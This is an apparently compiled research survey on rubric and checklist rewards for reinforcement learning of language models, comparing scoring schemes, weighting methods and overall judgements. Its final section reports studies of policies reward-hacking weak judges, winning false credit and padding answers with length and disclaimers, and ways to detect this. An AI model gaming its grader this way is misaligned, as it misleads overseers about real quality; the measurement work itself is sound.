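| Reward | Below 0.01 | 0.01–0.1 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.9–0.99 | Above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3.38 | 2.02 | 0.73 | 2.01 | 3.34 |
| Probability | 1.88 | 1.70 | 0.83 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Random 0 or 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

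With log-odds, a response the judge is almost certain about has more than three times the average influence. In the last row, the reward is 1 with the stated probability and 0 otherwise. Real judges usually return whichever answer is more likely, so their 0/1 rewards would tie more often than the simulated ones.

The extra weight helps only if confident verdicts are more often right, and the judges in the section on error rates shared many confident mistakes. Log-odds rarely produce ties, so they almost always provide some training signal. Wang and colleagues count this as a benefit, but the signal may be noise. If four equally good responses had probabilities of 0.990, 0.991, 0.992 and 0.993, dividing by the standard deviation would stretch these differences into advantages from about −1.3 to +1.4.

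Wang and colleagues grade each response on one principle, so they don't need to add log-odds across checks. When developers do add them, one confident verdict can outweigh several less confident ones. Suppose response A gets probabilities of "yes" of 0.99, 0.25 and 0.25 on three checks, and response B gets 0.65 on all three. A's log-odds add up to 2.4 and B's to 1.9, so A scores higher even though it passes only one check and B passes all three.

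Even so, log-odds ranked responses far better than simple counting in Fan and colleagues' experiments. Fan and colleagues counted a group of responses as correctly ranked only if every response that met more criteria got a higher score, so a tie between responses that met different numbers of criteria was an error.

| Score added across criteria | Groups ranked correctly, PointRubric | Groups ranked correctly, RubricHub-6 |
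|---|---|---|
| Yes = 1, no = 0 | 31.4% | 2.3% |
| Probability of yes | 74.6% | 13.5% |
| Log-odds | 75.3% | 14.9% |

Plain probabilities do almost as well as log-odds, so most of the improvement over counting seems to come from having fewer ties, not from giving confident verdicts extra weight. Fan and colleagues' own method keeps the log-odds but limits extreme values. It estimates a typical low and high score from the current group and moves any score outside that range to the nearer limit. This method beat the others in their comparison on every ranking measure, and a policy trained with it got the best score on the WritingBench benchmark.

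### Ties among the best responses

Ties matter most among good responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why with a standard result about training that rewards a high score but penalises drifting from the starting model. The ideal policy for that objective is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 0.9 gains 7.4 times as much probability as one that scores 0.7, and about 3,000 times as much as one that scores 0.1. After enough training, the policy writes mostly high-scoring responses, so misranking two bad ones makes little difference.

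The team calculated how different errors in the reward would affect the policy's win rate. If the reward puts the best responses in reverse order, the win rate collapses as the policy moves away from the starting model. The win rate still approaches the best possible if the reward ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly and misjudges the rest. The team assumed that scores are spread as evenly as true quality, but a short list of yes/no checks often gives many good responses full marks.

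In their measurements, rubrics were less accurate at comparing responses from a strong model, where accuracy matters most. Rubrics written from the prompt alone picked the better response in only 40.3% of these pairs, compared with 66.2% of pairs from a weak model. Ties counted as wrong, so the lower figure probably reflects many ties rather than a preference for worse responses.

To break the ties, a language model compares the two highest-scoring responses to a prompt and adds or refines criteria based on their differences. The procedure then scores all the candidates again and repeats. In one medical example, two strong responses were tied until the model added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The table shows how the source of the compared responses affected the result.

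| Responses used to refine the rubric | Accuracy on strong responses | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| one pair from a good model | 42.2% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| one pair from a better model | 45.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| four pairs from the better model | 49.2% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| four pairs from various strong models | 47.9% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

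The win rates compare the trained policy with Qwen3-8B, a stronger relative of its starting model. The team deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge these comparisons, so that differences between two models' preferences wouldn't affect the result. The policies also improved from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria.

Tian and colleagues' method for replacing mastered criteria also looks for differences between responses, but it compares the policy's own responses with each other. Responses from stronger models can reveal differences that the policy hasn't yet produced. The two approaches could be combined by using stronger models' responses to write the list of criteria before training and the policy's own responses to update it.

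### Criteria that depend on one another

Adding up checks assumes that passing each one is valuable regardless of the others. Suppose one check is for whether a response gives the correct maximum daily dose of a drug, and another is for whether it converts that dose into a number of tablets. A response that wrongly gives the maximum as 6 grams but correctly converts this to twelve 500 mg tablets gets credit for the conversion, even though the conversion makes the mistake easier to act on.

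Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a method called GEAR for such cases. Before training, a language model identifies which criteria depend on which others. If a criterion depends on one other, GEAR adjusts its score as follows:

adjusted score = own score × (parent's score + (1 − parent's score) × λ)

A criterion's parent is the criterion it depends on, and λ is the share of its credit that it keeps if the parent fails. The default λ is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion applies only when the parent is met. For example, a penalty for missing caveats may make sense only if the response gives clinical advice.

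If the conversion check scores 0.9 and the correct-maximum check scores 0.1, GEAR reduces the conversion's score to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25 under a strong dependency. Hard gating is simpler. It treats the parent check as pass or fail and gives the conversion zero if the parent fails. The difference matters when the judge is unsure. If the correct-maximum check scores 0.4, GEAR gives the conversion 0.47, while hard gating with a cut-off of 0.5 gives it zero.

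Dependencies are common. On HealthBench, rubrics averaged 11.5 criteria and 10.9 dependencies. Lv and colleagues trained two small policies and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted share | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the dependencies. It is a limited veto that cancels only the dependent criteria, not the whole reward, but the result suggests that strict vetoes are risky when the judge is unreliable.

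GEAR's improvement depends on which criteria lose credit. When the same number of dependencies were placed at random, the medical score was 55.8, compared with 62.9 for GEAR and 56.7 for the weighted share. But GEAR also removes a lot of legitimate credit. In human-labelled cases, it kept only 65% of the credit for criteria whose parents were satisfied.

A simpler fix achieved about half of GEAR's gain. When the team wrote the condition into the dependent criterion and used an ordinary weighted share, the average across both policies rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. In the paracetamol rubric, the criterion would become "Does it give the correct maximum and convert it into tablets?" This goes against the usual advice to test one thing per item, but a developer can do it without changing the training code.

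### When weights stop matching what the policy can learn

A check can be important and still provide no training signal. *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains agents, writes the GRPO advantage as a sum over checks:

advantage = sum of [weight × (verdict − group's pass rate)] / (total weight × standard deviation)

If all the responses pass a check, or all of them fail it, every verdict equals the pass rate and the check contributes nothing.

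Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured how often this happens. They sampled groups of responses to 1,300 prompts from two untrained policies. On 17% to 26% of the criteria, every response in the group passed, and on another 20% to 33%, every response failed. These criteria carried 45% to 51% of the weight within their categories. Human importance weights were almost unrelated to how much the responses differed on a criterion.

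Their method, POW3R, changes the weights after each pass through the data. It multiplies each human-assigned weight by a factor that rises with the standard deviation of the verdicts across the group of responses. This deviation is greatest when half the responses pass. Limits on the factor prevent any criterion from disappearing, and each category, such as accuracy or style, keeps its share of the total. Across three policies on each of two datasets, POW3R outperformed the fixed alternatives in 24 of 30 comparisons. It reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps.

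POW3R can help only by changing the balance among the checks whose results vary between responses. If half the weight lies on checks that every response passes, the rewards vary half as much, but GRPO cancels this by dividing by the standard deviation. Moving that weight to the remaining checks in proportion to their existing weights would therefore leave every advantage unchanged. The balance does change if, for example, all responses pass three of the four accuracy checks. Most of the category's weight then moves to the fourth, which counts for more relative to the style checks. Unequal weights can also break ties between responses that pass different checks.

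This is risky because responses can get different verdicts for the wrong reason. For example, a judge that answered at random would pass about half the responses, and POW3R would treat the check as highly informative. Developers should therefore measure a check's error rates before letting its weight rise.

Other methods adjust the weights differently. *CompoWorld* gives more weight to checks with low pass rates, so a check that one response in 16 passes counts for more than one that 15 pass. POW3R would give both the same factor. *Focal Reward* (2026) also shifts weight towards criteria with more room for improvement. According to *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), DIVA ignores human weights and weights each check only by the variance of its verdicts. A style check that eight of 16 responses pass would then count about four times as much as a safety check that 15 pass, even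 though the one failing response might be dangerous.

Fan and Yoon offer more protection against this. They sort criteria into four classes, from nice-to-have to contraindication, and adjust the weights of similar criteria together, under constraints that preserve the rubric's priorities. A grading pass independent of the training reward identifies which requirements the policy still fails.

Whatever the method, the developer should still evaluate with the original weights, as Tyagi and colleagues do, so that scores from different stages of training remain comparable.

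## Comparing checks with a single overall judgement

Writing, weighting and updating checks takes work that a developer could avoid by asking the judge for one overall score. Researchers have compared the two approaches by training policies on each and by testing which ranks responses more accurately. Policies trained on written checks have usually done better than those trained on an overall score from the same judge. Which approach ranks responses more accurately depends on how the good and bad responses differ.

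### Wang and colleagues' training result

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model that reasons before it responds, with rewards from their reasoning judge. For comparison, they trained the same starting model with rewards from their Bradley-Terry model.

| Policy | MT-Bench | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.38 | 44.0 | 67.6 |
| Bradley-Terry reward | 9.45 | 47.5 | 67.4 |
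| Yes/no reward | 9.50 | 55.6 | 70.3 |

Language models score all three benchmarks. On Arena Hard v2, which consists mainly of coding and mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each response with one from OpenAI's o3-mini, and a score of 50 means a draw. The yes/no reward raised the score by 11.6 points and the Bradley-Terry reward by 3.5. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the gap.

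The comparison still can't show that naming principles caused the improvement. The yes/no reward came from a judge that reasons for over ten seconds, while the Bradley-Terry model scores a response in a fraction of a second. The two models also started from different base models, and training the reasoning judge took 17 times as much compute.

Reasoning probably matters on a benchmark with a lot of code. On JudgeBench's coding pairs, the reasoning judge beats the Bradley-Terry model by 19 points, while the one-token yes/no judge beats it by only about 10. The 49-billion-parameter reasoning judge that NVIDIA had trained on similar data without named principles would have been a closer baseline. Wang and colleagues include it in their reward-model tests but don't train a policy with it.

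Training another policy, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with the one-token judge raised its Arena Hard v2 score from 5.7 to 11.9, so the fast judge can also supply a useful reward. But the paper has no matching Llama policy trained with the Bradley-Terry model, which would be needed to separate the effect of principles from that of reasoning.

Style could also account for some of the gain. Arena Hard offers a correction for length and formatting, but Wang and colleagues left it out because its results depend on which other models' judgements are stored on the computer. With the correction, DeepSeek R1 scored 58.0 on the official leaderboard and 50.1 when they reran the script. Leaving it out makes the scores reproducible, but responses may score higher just for being longer or better formatted.

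In this experiment, each response gets a verdict on just one principle, so it doesn't test splitting a judgement into parts. The experiments that do test this have one judge grade the same responses with and without a list of checks.

### The same judge with and without a list

Gunjal and colleagues trained small policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the baseline, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 with no further guidance. In other versions, the judge's prompt also included a reference answer or a list of criteria. The table gives the policies' scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

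| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| nothing | 23.9% |
| a reference answer | 31.7% |
| a list written by GPT-4o-mini without a reference answer | 32.7% |
| a list written by o3-mini with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The third row is the most informative because the same small model wrote the list and applied it. The reward used no outside expertise, yet the policy scored 8.8 points higher than with the bare rating. Working out the requirements in advance seems to help even when the judge could in principle have worked them out while grading. A reference answer alone helps almost as much, so a developer who has good reference answers gains less from adding a list.

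In every row, however, the judge used the lists as guidance for a single rating from 1 to 10, rather than giving a yes/no verdict on each item. Gunjal and colleagues' version with separate yes/no verdicts did less well overall, as described in the section on combining answers. Their results are stronger evidence for writing the criteria down than for using yes/no verdicts.

HealthBench also favours this kind of training. It grades responses against physicians' lists, and GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, is a more independent test. The best list-based policy outperformed the policy trained on the bare rating by at most 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

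The benefit also varies with the judge. On the team's own medical data, policies trained with a list scored 4.7 points higher than those trained with bare ratings when the judge was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the 14-billion-parameter version, the difference was 0.1 points.

Viswanathan and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. A 72-billion-parameter judge scored pairs of responses either on each checklist item or as a whole, using nearly the same instructions. It gave scores from 0 to 100, even though each checklist item was worded as a yes/no question. The researchers then trained a small policy on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better response in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. They trained other policies on pairs ranked by two existing reward models,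 Skywork and ArmoRM.

| Source of the ranking | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| judge, overall score | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| judge, checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

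The policy improved on all five benchmarks with the checklist but got worse on all of them with the overall score. The judge's scores for two Spanish translations suggest why. It gave an overall score of 100 to both the correct translation and the garbled one that a program had wrongly passed. With the checklist, it gave the correct one 95.2 and the garbled one 0.

The checklist policy had some advantages besides the list. The judge produced 25 scores for each checklist item but only 25 for an overall judgement, so a response with five items got 125 scores. The extra scores probably aren't the main reason the checklist policy did better, because on IFEval and InFoBench the checklist worked about as well with three or five scores per item. Programs also scored some items, but without the programs the policy still reached 73.8 on FollowBench, well above the 70.3 from overall scores.

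The paper's title overstates how well checklists compare with reward models. The Skywork reward model produced a slightly better policy than checklists did on Arena-Hard and a much better one on AlpacaEval, where correcting for length reduces its lead from 8.6 to 4.4 points. The paper's results don't show that checklists consistently outperform reward models that give a single score, though Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that they do.

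A checklist reward does best on benchmarks that resemble checklists, while an overall reward does best on those that ask for an overall preference. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench count how many of a prompt's requirements a response meets, though only IFEval does this entirely with code. In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a language model judges which response is better.

### Tool use and search queries

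Later work extends checks to tasks in which the model acts as well as writes. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to hold long conversations and call tools such as search engines. GPT-5 wrote yes/no checks for each turn, based on a recorded conversation. In one conversation, the user wanted a caption for a van advert, but only if the monthly payment was under $500. It wasn't, so the check was whether the assistant suggested a cheaper option instead of writing the caption.

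The trained model scored 26.8 on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service tasks, compared with 18.4 for a model trained to imitate the same conversations. On ToolSandbox, the scores were 68.2 and 55.3. The trained model also outscored its judge there by three points. This suggests that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one when it only has to confirm specific events, although GPT-5 wrote the checks.

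When the team credited each check to the step that satisfied it, the policy learned faster at first, but training then collapsed. Giving the whole conversation a single reward was slower but stable. Because the team compared checks only with imitation, the experiment doesn't show whether a single overall judgement of each conversation would have worked as well.

The same gap affects *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, October 2026), a study from the investment company Vanguard. The team trained a small model to turn questions into better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades, and the team condensed the explanations into four criteria, such as keeping the question's intent and its key names. A judge scored each query 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, and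 the reward combined these scores with a measure of how well the query retrieved the answer.

Searching with the original questions returned the answer in the top three passages 71.9% of the time. A policy trained on the retrieval measure alone did no better (71.9%), while adding the experts' criteria raised the figure to between 73.6% and 74.0%, depending on their weight. These results were scored against an answer key, so they don't depend on a language model's preferences. But Bansal and colleagues never had the judge give the query a single overall score, so the gain could have come from using a judge at all rather than from using separate criteria. They also tested on general-knowledge questions, which are more likely to have a known answer, instead of financial ones.

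### Ranking legal work

A judge that ranks responses well doesn't necessarily provide good rewards for training. Skywork is much better than checklists at picking preferred responses on RewardBench, but training with its rewards produced worse policies on the instruction-following benchmarks. Ranking tests are still useful because they can check a judge against a known order without training a policy.

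The strongest evidence against using checklists to rank responses comes from law. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers evaluated responses to 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses at three levels of quality for each task. The lawyers either scored a response against a detailed checklist written by other legal experts, or compared two responses to the same task and chose the better one.

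The researchers then measured how closely each method recovered the intended order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

With three versions (n = 3), the correct order gives 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5, reversing the order gives −1, and random orders average 0. Over the 30 tasks, the mean was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for list scores. Comparisons also took less than half as much of the lawyers' time, and the advantage held when language models did the grading.

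Those two correlations describe many judgements combined. Individual comparisons favoured the intended version 66.9% of the time, and individual list scores did so 54.2% of the time. The dataset has about 17 comparisons for each pair of versions. If judgements were independent, a majority of 17 would be right 93% of the time at the first rate and 64% at the second, so combining them would widen the gap from 13 points to 29. A training reward usually uses one judgement per response, so the single-judgement figures are the better guide to training.

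Yang and colleagues tested both methods against the order that the prompts were meant to produce, not a ranking by experts. They had a good reason, since defining quality by either lists or comparisons would have favoured that method. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience also confirmed that the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. The comparisons recovered the order so well that the differences must have been visible to lawyers, but the lists largely missed them.

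Even so, the test may suit comparisons unusually well. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of legal grading, objects that the prompts changed every aspect of quality at once and that nobody had validated the checklists. An overall impression is enough to identify a version that is better in every respect, but a checklist is more useful when a polished memo contains one serious error.

Gunjal and colleagues built their test pairs in the opposite way and found that lists worked better. They took about 3,000 medical responses that clinicians had approved and had a model make each one worse, for example by removing a safety warning or the details of a dose. Judge models of every size chose the original more often when they had a list. Lists of required content are naturally good at detecting missing content, while comparisons are good at detecting a general decline in quality.

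In JudgmentBench, the lawyers either judged one version in parts or compared two versions as wholes, so the results also don't show which of these two differences mattered. Other evidence suggests that lists of checks and comparisons work well together. In RubricBench, judges saw both responses, and human-written lists still made them much more accurate. Nagl also reports that a judge that compared US law exam answers in pairs, given the list, did about as well as one that scored each answer individually against the list.

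Pairwise comparison takes few enough calls to be practical in training, at least for small groups. Comparing every pair among n responses takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, which is 6 for a group of four and 120 for a group of 16. Running ten checks on each response in separate calls would take 40 and 160. For the group of 16, the comparisons produce only a ranking, but the developer can also use the check verdicts to see which requirements each response missed.

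### Experts grading without a list

Overall judgements have a well-known weakness when people make them, which is that people disagree. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, where 1 would mean that differences between grades reflected only differences between essays. For the average of all 17, it was 0.96. A standard formula predicts this improvement:

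reliability of an average of k graders = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.58 and k = 17, the result is 0.96. The professors' individual quirks largely cancel out in the average. Asking one language model the same question 17 times wouldn't have this effect, because most of its errors would repeat.

Written lists reduce disagreement between human graders, and Nagl finds that a task-specific list does more than anything else to bring a model's grades closer to people's. He recommends lists partly because German law requires examiners to give candidates the essential reasons for a grade, and a preference between two scripts doesn't provide those reasons.

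### Checklists in clinical examinations

Medical schools have faced the same choice for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination, each candidate moves through a series of stations, examining a patient at one and explaining a treatment at another. Examiners tick off actions on a checklist, give a global rating of the whole performance, or do both. According to *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, a comparison from Saudi Arabia, checklists add objectivity but often fail to capture why someone performed badly, while global ratings are more comprehensive but open to bias.

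Checklists aren't always reliable. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, examiners assessed 144 doctors with a checklist, a nine-item scale of broader competencies and a global rating. The checklist had poor reliability, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with the global rating, compared with 0.85 for the competency scale.

The high figure might reflect a halo effect, if an examiner's general impression shaped both sets of marks. A written knowledge test, which is a more independent comparison, had a correlation of 0.27 with the global rating and 0.14 with the checklist. This favours the global rating, but with 142 test results the difference could be due to chance.

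Examiners also want a score that rises with experience. According to *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound, earlier research suggested that experts' global ratings measure growing competence better than checklists do. One likely reason is that an experienced doctor can reach the right diagnosis with fewer questions, and so earn fewer ticks than a careful student. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* also finds growing evidence that ratings of broad areas, such as communication, are more reliable than checklists and better at separating levels of competence, but it concludes that no single method is best.

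The ultrasound study itself is an exception. Among 45 physicians, both the checklist and the global rating distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. The paper suggests that the checklist worked because it scored each item on a five-point scale, whereas most checklists offer only yes or no. It may also have helped that everyone scanned a healthy person under the same conditions.

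Binary items can work very well when the procedure is fixed. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* tested a 22-item list for washing the hands and putting on a sterile gown and gloves. Observers agreed almost perfectly (0.99 out of a maximum of 1), and the scores separated novices from more experienced staff. The analysis excluded two items about gloves because every participant had completed them. Similarly, a check that every response passes is uninformative under GRPO because it doesn't distinguish between responses.

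### Which tasks suit decomposition

A checklist suits scrubbing for surgery because experts can list the steps in advance, each step matters whatever else the person does, and an observer can see whether it was done. A checklist also suits much of the paracetamol response. For example, the response must state the maximum daily dose, and good writing elsewhere does not make up for leaving it out.

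Separate checks also suit prompts with several explicit requirements, because an overall judge can easily reward a fluent response that misses one of them. Viswanathan and colleagues found their largest gain on FollowBench for constraints on content, such as asking that a discussion of interest rates cover the effect of inflation. Their method raised the rate at which the policy met all such constraints from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training with Skywork lowered it to 52.8%.

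A letter to a landlord is harder to split into checks, because what matters is whether it will persuade, and that depends on how its parts work together. A list can require the date, the broken boiler, a deadline for the repair and a polite tone. Two letters might meet all four requirements, yet one opens with the request while the other puts it after three paragraphs of complaint. The developer could add a check for the position of the request, but the next pair of letters would differ in some other way.

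Checklists are also risky for tasks with several good solutions, even when each solution is easy to check. A list based on one reference answer will fail a response that uses a different valid solution. German examination law forbids examiners from treating a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong. Nagl found no study that had tested automatic graders of legal answers on such alternative solutions.

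German law also bars examiners from penalising the same error again in the steps that follow from it. GEAR does nearly the opposite, removing credit from a criterion when the one it depends on fails. When a response gives the wrong maximum dose but converts it correctly into tablets, an examiner measuring skill should credit the conversion, but a developer training a medical assistant shouldn't, because users might act on the result. How to split a judgement therefore depends on what the score is for, as well as on the task.

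Many tasks have some parts that suit checks and others that suit an overall judgement, and a developer can use both methods on them. The judge could first apply the checks that every good response must pass, then compare the responses that remain. For example, it could reject letters that leave out the deadline, then favour the more persuasive letter in each comparison. If five of 16 letters passed, ranking them by comparing every pair would take ten comparisons.

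To find out whether a list of checks helps on a particular task, a team could have one judge grade the same responses both one at a time and side by side, with and without the list. All four conditions should use the same number of calls, and people who haven't seen the list should decide which responses are better. Half the pairs of responses should differ by one specific omission, which favours the list, and half in general quality, which favours an overall judgement. If the list helps only with the omissions, the team should keep it for those and use a single overall judgement for everything else.

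## Detecting a model that satisfies the checks without improving

A rising reward doesn't prove that a policy is improving, because the policy may have learned to pass more checks without writing better responses. This can happen even if the judge answers every check correctly.

Suppose the policy starts ending its paracetamol responses with "Take care if you use other medicines", and the judge gives a false yes by accepting this as the warning about cold remedies. Now suppose every verdict is right, but the responses grow to 900 words. They state the daily maximum in the ninth paragraph, after advice on sleep and posture, and next to a wrong claim about alcohol that no check covers. These responses get a perfect score, but a patient would be better off with a shorter one.

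A better judge with the same list would expose the first problem, but the second only shows up when someone evaluates the responses without the list. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study published in May by the data company Scale AI.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts. A language model had written the rubrics. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses on the same criteria but never supplied rewards.

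Before training, the team compared each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority:

| Judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Yes where panel says no | No where panel says yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all verdicts, since each row adds up to 100% apart from rounding. The paper calls them false-positive and false-negative rates, but they look lower than the error rates used elsewhere in this report because of that difference. If the responses met 30% of the criteria, close to the paper's figure for the untrained medical policy, GPT-4o-mini's false-yes rate on medical prompts would be 10.3/70, or 15%, and its false-no rate would be 6.8/30, or 23%. On the same assumption,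 its false-yes rate in science would be 28%.

### The exploitation rate

To see whether the policy was learning to exploit such errors, the team compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They picked out the criteria that had changed from no to yes under the training judge and calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of new yeses that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new yeses

An invented example with the paracetamol prompt:

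| Check | Weight | Judge, step 100 | Judge, step 125 | Panel yeses, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the daily maximum | 5 | no | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Warns about cold remedies | 4 | no | yes | 0 of 3 |
| Advises medical help after an overdose | 3 | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
| Is clearly written | 2 | yes | yes | 0 of 3 |

The new yeses have a total weight of 12. The whole panel rejects only the one about cold remedies, which has a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. The overdose check doesn't count as a mistake because one panel member accepted it. The verdict on clarity is also wrong, but it doesn't count because it isn't new.

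With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in the medical run and from 63% to 75% in the science run. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. A more capable policy doesn't solve the problem, since policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise under the weak judge as the one with 7 billion.

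Part of the rise might be arithmetic. Once a policy has learned most of what it can, few of its new yeses are genuine, so the wrong ones make up a larger share even if they are no more common than before. But the policy also later got worse on HealthBench, an outside test. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and finished at 31.6%.

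The 15–21% under the strong judge is harder to interpret, because some of the yeses that the panel rejected may have been correct. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, on another set of responses, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did.

### How the judges go wrong

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 wrong yeses from the four runs, and a smaller model sorted them into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented.

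| Error | Share | Criterion | Response that gets a false yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | "gives the dose and the minimum interval" | gives only the dose |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | "states that the maximum is 4 g a day" | "Follow the directions on the packet" |
| Matching only the general topic | 29.4% | "warns that many cold remedies contain paracetamol" | "Take care if you use other medicines" |

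The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each type made up nearly the same share of both judges' mistakes. Both judges already had instructions to answer no if any part of a criterion was unmet, so splitting compound criteria is more likely to prevent the first error than repeating the instruction.

Fan and Yoon tested whether a yes depends on the required content. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion. GPT-4o-mini kept 82.0% of its yes grades, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini kept 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and left the required content in place, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content reduced yes grades by only 11 percentage points more than removing generic statements. The result depends on GPT-5.5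 having deleted all the relevant content, which a developer can check by hand on a sample of the edits. Developers can run the same test on any judge.

### A signal that needs no judge

A panel of three expensive models is often unaffordable, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure based only on the policy's own probabilities, the self-internalization gap. The procedure is as follows:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
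2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these responses with the rubric in its instructions.
3. Calculate the same average with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

If the averages are −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. If the average without the rubric later rises to −1.1, the gap shrinks to −0.2. The policy has become more likely to write the kind of response it writes with the rubric even when it can't read the rubric.

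This is a useful target because the policy is far better at meeting criteria when its instructions include them. The panel scored the untrained medical policy at 75% with the rubric and 25% without it. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 38%.

In all four runs, the gap was strongly correlated with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising until or nearly until the end. A developer could therefore have used the gap to tell roughly when to stop training.

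The gap doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. It also can't detect an incomplete list, because it measures progress towards responses that follow the list. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of the medical run, even though judges without the rubric rated the later responses as worse.

### When the verdicts are right but the list is incomplete

At the end of that run, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained policy's responses with the original model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7:

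| Quality | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average response had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The overall rating fell even when training used the better judge, and it fell about twice as far with the weak one.

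The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward including content. The team sorted 12,956 criteria into presence-based criteria, which ask for something to appear, and absence-based criteria, which penalise false or unwanted content. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

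Suppose a rubric has 18 presence-based and 2 absence-based checks, all with the same weight. If a policy adds material that makes it pass four more presence-based checks but start failing both absence-based ones, its score still rises by 0.10, so the rubric rewards adding material.

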